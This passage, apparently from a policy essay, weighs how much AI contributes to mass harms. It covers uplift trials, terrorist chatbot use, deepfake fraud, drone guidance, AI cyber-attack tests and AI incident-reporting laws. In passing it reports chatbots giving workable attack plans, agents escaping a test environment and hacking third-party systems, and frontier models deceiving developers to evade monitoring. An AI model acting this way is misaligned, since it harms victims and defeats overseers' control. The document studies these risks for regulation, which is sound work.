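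The number of attempted attacks depends partly on how many people are able to carry one out. Literary Hub's *What the Rise of AI-Powered Weapons Reveals* cites an estimate that only 30,000 people in the world have the skills to create a new pathogen. It argues that if chatbots raised that number to 300,000, the probability of a bioterrorist attack should rise tenfold.

That holds only if the newcomers are as able and as willing as the people already on the list, and they might differ in both. A chatbot could make someone barely competent, while most existing experts are far more capable. The newcomers might also be more willing to kill, because years of training and a career may screen out many people who want to, and a chatbot doesn't. The risk also grows in proportion to the number of capable people only while the probability is small. If 30,000 capable people imply a 1% chance of an attack,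 ten times as many imply nearly 10%, but a starting chance of 10% would rise to about 65%, not 100%.

### A trial with 153 novices

Almost nobody can measure p₁ and p₀ for real attacks, but researchers can measure them for harmless tasks that need similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to both AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of.

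The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous biology answers were switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

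The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept cells alive and growing, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

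Access to AI made no significant difference to the main measure, and slightly fewer people finished with it than without it. But the result does not rule out a large effect, because the interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate. A doubling, the point at which a court might say that AI probably made the difference, is well within that range.

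The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given how few people in the internet group succeeded, they calculated that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing with AI.

The researchers therefore built a second estimate after the fact from the combined results of all five tasks. It suggests that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. By the formula, about 30% of successes would be due to AI. At the top of the interval, a factor of 2.62, the share would be 62%. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is decent evidence of a modest benefit, though weaker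 than a result on the registered measure would have been.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use for one of the core tasks, and a beginner had little chance of noticing the errors.

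### What a null average leaves open

The trial is good evidence against the fear that mid-2025 chatbots could turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist over a summer. It is much weaker evidence about a single capable attacker. Suppose AI does nothing for 95 of every 100 beginners but raises the other five from a 5% chance of success to 50%. The average rises from 5% to 7.25%. In a group of 77 people, that's fewer than two extra successes, too few to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Yet among the people AI helped, 90% of successes would be due to it, and an attack would need only one of those people.

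Hong and colleagues checked whether some participants gained more than others. They found no sign that the benefit depended on reasoning ability or earlier experience with biology or AI, and participants who used the models more did no better. This is some evidence against a hidden group of talented people who gained more. But they could run these checks only on the cell-growing task, the one core task that many people completed. The trial also admitted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A trained biologist could spot the wrong answers that misled the beginners and might gain more from the right ones. An expert also starts with a higher p₀, so a larger gain in percentage points could still be a smaller share.

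In other ways the trial was easier than an attack would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to get a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, all in secret, and the filters would be on unless the attacker found a way around them.

The trial's results also may not hold for later models. It ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because models, the tools around them and people's skill in using them all keep improving. Other studies don't yet form a clear trend. As *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found in 2024 that help from a language model did not significantly improve planning for a biological attack, while a RAND study of December 2025 found that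 current models could guide users through technical processes that biological weapons require. The two studies used different methods and measured different outcomes. The December 2025 finding is about what models can explain, which could raise p₁, but it doesn't show what the same users would have managed without them.

### What terrorists have done with chatbots

Records of real plots concern actual attackers, but those attackers were not randomly assigned to use AI. One of the most careful collections is *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague. It identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave support. It focused on planning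 and preparation and set aside propaganda, where AI is already common.

The twelve plots show that would-be attackers ask chatbots for help, but not how much that help mattered, because the collection contains only plots that involved AI. To estimate p₀, we would need to find similar plotters who didn't use a chatbot and know how many in each group succeeded. It's also hard to tell how surprising twelve is. More than a billion people use AI, and a teenager planning anything in 2026 may well ask a chatbot, as an earlier teenager would have used a search engine. In one case ICCT describes, Montreal police said only that a teenager they suspected of planning a school attack had allegedly used AI in the planning.

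Even when an attack kills people, it can be hard to tell whether the AI tool made a difference. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that a group aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. People built bombs long before chatbots existed, so p₀ was clearly above zero, and we can't tell from the group's use of ChatGPT whether it needed the tool. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, makes a stronger claim. Its machine-written explanation calls the AI's role in such attacks "pivotal" because the AI provides information that facilitates them. But a library can also provide such information, so that reason isn't enough to make the AI's role pivotal.

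Interviews better show what attackers think they gain. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, draws on conversations with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said that they began using AI years ago. According to ICCT's summary of this research, the group used chatbots to make its weapons and tactics more effective. Boko Haram had already been killing people for years, so AI probably affected the scale of its attacks more than whether they succeeded at all. The former members could be overestimating the help, as the people without AI in the Boston trial did, but they had at least used it in earnest. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich's judgment that the group's use "remains conventional", though some former members said that it had considered mass-casualty weapons.

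Tests of the chatbots themselves have produced more alarming headlines. Juelich reports that in November 2026 investigators at the US Government Accountability Office announced that they had obtained workable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and a third of them gave answers that it judged helpful to terrorists. These results show that refusals are unreliable, which a regulator needs to know. They don't measure uplift, because nobody compared the plans with what the same investigators could have written using a search engine.

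*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". That seems about right for conventional attacks, because so many people can already carry them out. It is less convincing for biological attacks, where p₀ is tiny for almost everyone and even a modest rise in competence could multiply the number of capable people. A cumulative effect can also be large. If AI adds a few attempts and a few deaths at a time, each attack will look like earlier ones, and the increase will be visible only in the totals.

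The Belfer pre-mortem ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Before anyone can score those predictions, they will have to agree on which attack was the first, and that depends on what "enabled" means. It could mean that the attackers used AI, that AI improved their chances, or that they would probably have failed without it. Investigators could establish from chat logs within weeks that the attackers used AI. To show that the attackers would probably have failed without it, they would need evidence about similar people who tried without AI, and there may be hardly any for the first attack of its kind.

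## How simple machine-learning models contribute to large harms

Models much simpler than a chatbot have already contributed to some harms, and for these we can at least look for evidence of what would have happened without the model. A simple model can matter in at least four ways. It can make one step of a larger task easy when that step would otherwise be hard to get done. It can send its output directly to someone with the power to act on it. It can repeat a small error or a small gain thousands of times. It can also be easy to obtain and very hard to withdraw.

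### A scarce step done cheaply

In 2021 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, were preparing a talk for a conference on the misuse of science. Their software, MegaSyn, normally proposes new drugs and uses toxicity data to avoid dangerous ones. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* recounts how they had it look instead for toxic molecules similar to the nerve agent VX and left it running overnight. In under six hours it listed 40,000 molecules, including VX itself, other known chemical weapons and many new structures. The researchers used a 2015 Mac and publicly available data.

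That is about two molecules a second. A chemist who spent ten minutes sketching each one would need more than three working years.

This was a computer exercise, which the team published in 2022 as a warning. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, the software predicted that thousands of them would be more toxic than VX. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but did not establish that the molecules are toxic.

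Chemists discovered VX and the other known agents decades before MegaSyn existed, so a person who wants to kill with chemicals already has many to choose from. The hard part is making a substance and releasing it, and a list of structures doesn't help much with either. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent from the 1930s, without any machine learning. MegaSyn made it easier for drug designers to find candidate molecules, but finding candidates is probably not the main obstacle for an attacker. The new structures might matter more to a government weapons program that already has chemists and laboratories, but we can't say how much because nobody knows whether the structures would work.

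### Output that reaches someone who can act on it

Criminals used deepfakes, which are imitations of real people produced by a neural network, to steal $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup (Fortune, 2024). In mid-January 2024, an employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction, according to police statements in the South China Morning Post. The employee then joined a video call with people he took to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake made from public video and audio recordings, Business Insider reported. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts.

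A deepfake generator is more complex than a logistic regression, but it doesn't need general ability. In this case it only had to imitate a few faces and voices. People planned the fraud, opened the bank accounts and wrote the first message, and the employee already had the authority to pay. MCAS relied even less on human action, because its output moved the aircraft's tail directly.

The evidence about what would have happened without the model is unusually good, because the criminals first sent the employee a written message that didn't persuade him. *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), a University of Hong Kong notice, relays the police account that he suspected phishing and dismissed his doubts only after the call, because the people on it looked and sounded like his colleagues. The fake call therefore looks like a but-for cause of the loss.

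There are two reasons for some doubt. The account of the employee's thinking presumably comes from the employee, who had a reason to stress how convincing the criminals were after sending them $25 million. The criminals might also have found another way to reassure him, such as a phone call from a good mimic. Between 2013 and 2015, before deepfakes were common, a Lithuanian man got more than $100 million from Google and Facebook with forged invoices and emails.

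Hong Kong police said they had never seen a fake video conference in such a scheme before, so the employee had little reason to distrust one. The same software would presumably work less well on people who have heard about the Arup case.

### A small error repeated

The Dutch tax authorities' "risk classification model" also sent its output to people who could act on it, but did so for every family that applied for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, largely from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

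The tax authorities adopted the model in 2013 and developed it by comparing past applications that were correct with ones that were not. Each of its several dozen risk factors added one or more points, depending on the factor's weight, to the risk score of any application that met its criteria. One factor was citizenship, and applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher scores. The model also had a self-learning element, which could change how it scored without anyone reprogramming it. Otherwise it treated applications much as the hospital attacker's model treated email addresses.

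Applications with low scores went through automatically. A civil servant reviewed those with the highest scores without being told why the scores were high, and the family's payments stopped during the review.

People and rules then turned a high score into a disaster for the family. The civil servant could label the parents as fraudsters however small their mistake was. The authorities could reclaim everything the family had received because of a missing signature, and this easily came to tens of thousands of euros. If parents with the fraud label had to repay more than €3,000, officials assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. The tax authorities also had to recover enough to cover the cost of their fraud detection, so they had an incentive to seize money whether or not an accusation was correct. Some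 families lost their homes. By 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and the scandal had brought down the government.

Even a few points for citizenship, one of dozens of factors, can have a large effect because the model selected only the highest scores, where a small shift matters most. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that the model selects 1% of Dutch citizens. If non-citizens' scores have the same spread but are higher by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the model selects 3.4% of them, more than three times the rate for Dutch citizens.

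When a single model scores everyone, a family whose score is too high this year will probably score too high again when it renews its application. A thousand prejudiced caseworkers could do as much damage in total, but their prejudices would differ, so a family that one caseworker treated unfairly might have better luck with another the next year.

Many of these families might have suffered even without the model. The harsh rules applied to anyone who came under suspicion, and officials also picked people by hand. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty International doesn't claim that all the harm came from the discriminatory practices it describes. To estimate the model's share of the harm, we would need to know how many of the 42,000 parents it selected, and how many of those the officials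 would have found anyway. If the number of reviews depended mainly on how many civil servants were available, the model changed who came under suspicion more than how many people did.

Other welfare models raise the same difficulty. Lighthouse Reports analyzed a system that a major European city uses to select hundreds of people on welfare for investigation each year, partly based on their mental health history and the languages they speak. In Denmark, Amnesty found that 90% of the cases officials opened because of one model were not fraud, as Fortune (2024) reported. How bad that rate is depends on the alternative. If random checks would find fraud in only 1% of cases, a model that finds it in 10% lets officials catch the same number of people with a tenth as many investigations. Whether this is good for the innocent people who are still investigated depends on what an investigation does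 to them, and in the Netherlands it could ruin them.

### A small gain repeated

Small vision models on Ukrainian drones increase harm by making many attacks more effective, rather than by repeating an error. Attacks in a war may or may not count as disasters, but the drones are a good test of how much a small model can add to the damage people do.

A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link during the final approach, and the drone then misses. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, CSIS, 2025), based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes how a model can take over at this point. One company sells a module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100. The pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch, after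 which the drone no longer needs the radio link. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. Ukrainian companies train these models on small datasets so they can run on cheap chips.

Bondar's interviewees put the success rate at 70 to 80% with this guidance, compared with 10 to 20% without it. At the midpoints of these ranges, a thousand drones would hit 750 targets instead of 150.

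These may be the best estimates available, but they are uncertain because they come from people who make or use the drones, not from a controlled comparison, and a strike counts if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. In July 2024, when such drones were still rare, a Ukrainian official had already predicted a rate of about 80%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The maker of a newer drone, the Bumblebee, advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70%, but that figure comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026).

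The comparison also depends on what the pilot would have used instead. Jamming doesn't affect fiber-optic drones, which are connected to the pilot by a cable and need no AI. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in UAS Vision's *Accuracy Comparison of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* said that 10 to 30% of Ukrainian fiber-optic drones reach their targets at up to 15 kilometers, and up to 50% do with a 10-kilometer cable. Intercepted radio messages suggested a rate of about 80% for Russian ones. If AI guidance has a 75% success rate, the uplift formula gives very different results depending on which of these alternatives is used for comparison.

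| What the pilot would have used instead | Success rate | Share of guided hits owed to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drone, typical mission | 15% | 80% |
| Ordinary drone, highly skilled pilot | 40% | 47% |
| Ukrainian fiber-optic drone, 10-kilometer cable | up to 50% | at least 33% |
| Russian fiber-optic drone | 80% | none |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because a drone that reaches its target doesn't always do damage. Still, the model seems to matter most when the pilot is a beginner or a cable isn't practical. Pilots can learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day, whereas flying by hand takes long practice.

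The evidence for individual strikes is sometimes better than these averages. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* quotes a pilot who hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometers away and said there was "absolutely no way" he could have reached it without the guidance. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a Bumblebee that hit a Russian position after human-piloted drones had missed it.

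The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw". The drones' cameras couldn't recognize targets 500 meters away, and the drones had trouble following moving targets. A video from January 2024 showed a Russian drone locking onto an armored vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris. Both armies had turned to fiber-optic drones while they waited for the technology to improve.

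That assessment is now out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine began to put AI guidance on short-range drones on a large scale in 2025, and on longer-range ones in 2026. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that longer-range drones made 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. In the same month, Russia had its first net loss of territory in Ukraine in years. The timing suggests that AI guidance may have helped, but these drones also fly much further than earlier ones and cost only thousands of dollars each, so we can't credit the change to the vision model alone.

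A narrow definition would probably exclude these drones because the vision model is small and a person chooses the target. The Institute for the Study of War did not regard such drones as fully AI-enabled because they couldn't pick out targets by themselves. Yet if the figures for typical missions are roughly right, most of the hits by guided drones would not have happened without the model.

### Easy to obtain and hard to withdraw

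The software in these drones spread quickly because much of it was already public. Ukrainian engineers adapt open-source vision models. The American company Skydio developed its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes, then adapted it for military use. In 2024 about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance, and Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half to have it in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). The military could not plan for such an increase if each drone needed a rare model.

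The other cases are similar. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* describes machine learning in chemistry as accessible to anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge. The Arup criminals made their fakes from public recordings.

Once thousands of people have copied a small model onto their own machines, nobody can ban a user, add a filter or switch the model off, as a company can with a large model that it runs on its own servers. Ukrainian firms encrypt their guidance software so that Russia can't easily copy it from captured drones. CSIS reports that this works better than trying to protect the hardware, which an enemy can copy within weeks. But encryption protects only one company's version, and Russia had introduced its own drones with machine vision by late 2023.

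The Dutch model, by contrast, was hard to withdraw because hardly anyone outside the tax authorities knew it existed. Parents, journalists and politicians could not get meaningful information about how it worked, so they could not object to it.

It's hard to say what would have happened without a model this common. As with the five equally helpful chatbots, the better comparison is with a world that has no such models. But drones in that world would differ in many other ways, and so would the jamming equipment that armies developed to stop them.

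### Harms that depend on the model's ability

For some harms, sophistication makes a large difference. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

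The test is easier than attacking a well-defended network. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools and do not penalize a model for setting off alerts. But the test allows a direct comparison between a more advanced model and a less advanced one, which the other cases do not. A definition that treated all these models alike would ignore an important difference between them.

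*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI testing firm Irregular, reports a similar gap between two OpenAI models. On tests that require an attack from beginning to end, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra had one of 59%.

Long attacks are so sensitive to ability because the chances of failure multiply. If a model succeeds at each of 32 steps with probability q, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability

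P = q³²

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real steps are not independent, and a model that fails can often try again. But the arithmetic helps explain how a moderate improvement on separate tasks can turn near-certain failure into likely success. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, so some attacks are probably still too difficult for both.

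Each model in the simpler cases produced one kind of output, and people or machinery carried out the other steps, so no model had to complete a chain like this. We can test how much a model's ability mattered by imagining a much more advanced model in the same role.

| Harm | What limited it | Would a more advanced model have made it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits scandal | The number of applicants and the harshness of the rules | Probably not, and a more accurate model might have harmed fewer people |
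| Arup fraud | How much one employee could pay | Hardly, once the fakes were good enough |
| Drone strikes | Jamming, range and moving targets | Somewhat, though perfect guidance would add only a third to a 75% hit rate |
| Chemical attack using a list of toxic molecules | Making and releasing a substance | Hardly, unless it could also help with those steps |
| Break-in that takes many steps | Skill at every step | Yes, a great deal |

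A model's ability seems to affect harm most when the model itself must complete a long series of steps or find something that no expert has found. Ability seems to matter much less when the model sorts, recognizes or imitates, and someone else supplies the power to do damage. The same type of crime can require very different levels of ability. Breaking into a hospital through an unknown flaw takes a very capable attacker, but getting in through an employee who clicks on a link may take only a list of scores. Lavender was also just a scoring model, and its effect depended on an army ready to act on the scores.

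A harm can also move from one group to the other. A model that only lists toxic molecules is of little use to an amateur, but one that could guide an amateur through the laboratory work would be far more dangerous. The trial with 153 novices suggests that mid-2025 models were not yet very good at providing this kind of help in biology.

Even when causing harm requires a capable model, that capability doesn't stay scarce for long. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber ability, and its later tests found a smaller gap for progress up to February 2026. It cautioned that this finding might not hold for more recent jumps in ability, such as Mythos Preview's. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards cyber ability as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming,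 so developers can't easily avoid creating it. If the gap remains under a year, criminals will be able to run something like GPT-6 Astra on their own servers before the end of 2027, and by then it may no longer count as an advanced model.

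## Where laws and incident databases draw the line

California and New York both limit their AI disaster reporting laws to sophisticated models. A company has to report a disaster only if the model took more than a fixed amount of computation to train. The EU's main reporting duty depends on a system's purpose, not its size. Public incident databases accept almost any harm in which an AI system played a part.

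### California's SB 53

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model must have learned from a broad data set, produce general output and adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model that only designs proteins would therefore fall outside the law, however much computation went into it.

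The central term is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release, will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
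- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the second item contains an autonomy condition. If a frontier chatbot supplies the design for the toxic gas device in the railway station and 200 people die, the incident counts under the first item, even though the attacker built the device, carried it in and set it off. If the hospital attacker uses the same chatbot to pick targets and write the emails but approves each email before it goes out, the incident does not count, even if 200 patients die, because a person oversaw every step.

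The law's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks side by side and give no reason for treating them differently. One plausible reason is that criminals break into networks every day without AI, so a chatbot's help with one break-in often makes little difference, whereas very few people can make a weapon that kills hundreds. But that supports judging cases by how much the AI's help mattered, which a rule about oversight doesn't do.

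It is also unclear whose oversight counts. On a literal reading, a criminal who watches an agent's every move is overseeing it, which would take the attack outside the law, while a criminal who gives it one order and stops watching is not overseeing it. One could reply that oversight is only "meaningful" if it aims to prevent harm, but the text doesn't include that condition.

Of the four hypothetical cases with 200 deaths each, SB 53 covers at most one. The valve controller and the scoring model are far too small to qualify. The agent that broke into the ambulance dispatch servers carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, so it qualifies if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The water utility's chatbot doesn't qualify even if it was the largest model in the world, because giving an engineer a wrong dose is not help with a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control.

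Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained numbers), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

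The threshold of 50 people applies only to the second kind. One injury is enough for the first and third, and the fourth requires no harm. The law doesn't define "loss of control", and researchers disagree widely about what the phrase means, so a developer has some freedom to decide whether an injury falls under it. The developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If people are in imminent danger, it must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

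The words "single incident" could matter as much as the compute threshold. If copies of one frontier model, acting without supervision, stole $1 million from each of 1,500 companies over a year, the total would be $1.5 billion, but it would be hard to say whether this was one incident or 1,500. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm spread across many deployments of one model.

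### New York's two versions

New York's RAISE Act exists in two versions, with important differences in a few clauses. The governor signed the first in December 2025, with changes already negotiated, and signed the replacement on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) confirms that the replacement is the final law. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

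The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), centered on "critical harm", defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed what would be a serious crime with "no meaningful human intervention". An earlier Senate print used the phrase "limited human intervention", which would have covered more cases. For example, a person who glances at an agent's work once a day intervenes only to a limited degree, but that intervention may still be meaningful.

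The first version also dealt openly with the attacker's free choice. If an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only under three conditions:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

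This resembles the exceptions that courts already make for foreseeable crimes. The second condition is harder to meet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* identifies the phrase "probable consequence" as making New York's bill narrower than California's. Any given chatbot user is very unlikely to attack a railway station, but with hundreds of millions of users, it may be quite probable that one will try something similar. The bill doesn't specify which probability matters, and a court's answer could decide nearly every misuse case.

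The final law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals all of this and copies California's definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. This lowers the threshold from 100 people to more than 50 and removes the clause on intervening actors. A developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. New York keeps its deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage, so a stock market crash alone could not reach the $1 billion threshold.

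The final law is narrower in two other respects. One is that it leaves out smaller models that developers make by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. The first version covered such a model if the larger model was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. Covering these models was sensible, because distillation is one of the main ways a capable model can end up below a compute threshold.

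The current definition also seems to cover fewer near misses. Under the first version, a developer had to report a "safety incident" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and one kind was a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The agent that hacked into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 seems to fit that description well, if its model was large enough. The hack would probably not be a critical safety incident under the definition that both states now use, because nobody died or was injured and breaking into a third party's system doesn't deceive the developer. The intrusion at Hugging Face comes closer to qualifying because the models first escaped OpenAI's test environment, which might count as deceptively subverting the company's controls.

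### Instructions that anyone could find

Both laws exclude some of the help that AI models give attackers. The exclusion goes back to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 63 California's SB 53 passes the legislature* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

An early draft of SB 1047 used something close to an uplift test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 Wiener SJUD Analysis*, the draft concerned models that people could use for harms, such as a mass-casualty weapons attack, that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. Anyone applying this test would have had to estimate how well attackers would do without the model, which even a trial with 153 participants couldn't settle.

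The State of California's later *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) instead covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This is much easier to check, since an investigator can look for the same information in a library or on the web. SB 53 similarly excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form".

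In the railway station case, the exclusion and the but-for test lead to different results. If the old technical manual is in public libraries, the model's answer doesn't count under the exclusion, even if the attacker had never heard of the manual and would have given up without the model. Under the but-for test, the model would be a cause of those deaths. If the only copy of the manual is on the attacker's own shelf, the exclusion doesn't apply and the model's answer counts, although it made no difference under the but-for test.

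The phrase "substantially similar form" is open to interpretation, since a model that combines forty scattered papers into one working plan has arguably produced something that was not public before. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not protect a developer whose agent carried out steps of the attack.

SB 1047 and SB 53 both make an exception for information that is publicly available from another source. Under SB 1047, that source could be anything except a covered model, so the developer of a large chatbot could have been excused because a cheaper one below the compute threshold gave the same information. SB 53 improves on this by requiring a source "other than a foundation model". If five companies offer equally helpful chatbots, none of them can use the other four as an excuse. Comparing chatbots with other kinds of sources is the right way to judge whether AI made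 the difference. But SB 53 also drops the requirement that an ordinary person could access the information, so a design in an obscure journal that only a chemist could find might now count as public.

SB 1047 was broader than SB 53 on cyberattacks. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, whether a model conducted the attack or only provided "precise instructions" for it. If a criminal had locked thirty hospitals' computers by following a frontier model's instructions, SB 1047 would have covered the attack even though the model did not act autonomously. SB 53 covers such an attack only if the model conducts it without meaningful oversight. SB 53 therefore probably excludes the more common kind of AI-assisted attack, since human attackers still direct most of those on record.

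### The EU's "serious incident"

Under the EU AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, counts as serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results: a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough to qualify, and the definition sets no minimum for computation or autonomy.

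The duty to report is narrower than the definition. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI incident rule, applies to providers of high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act lists systems that decide who gets public benefits, so a successor to the Dutch tax authorities' model would probably qualify, even if it only weighted a few dozen risk factors. The Act does not list models that predict clicks on marketing emails, so the marketing firm that built the scoring model would not have to report the 200 deaths in the hospital attack. California's main AI incident rule would not require a report either, but for a different reason.

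The EU AI Act's *Article 73* (2024) requires a provider to report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. The European Commission's draft guidance on this duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), similarly holds that the incident must be "causal, or likely to be causal" for the harm.

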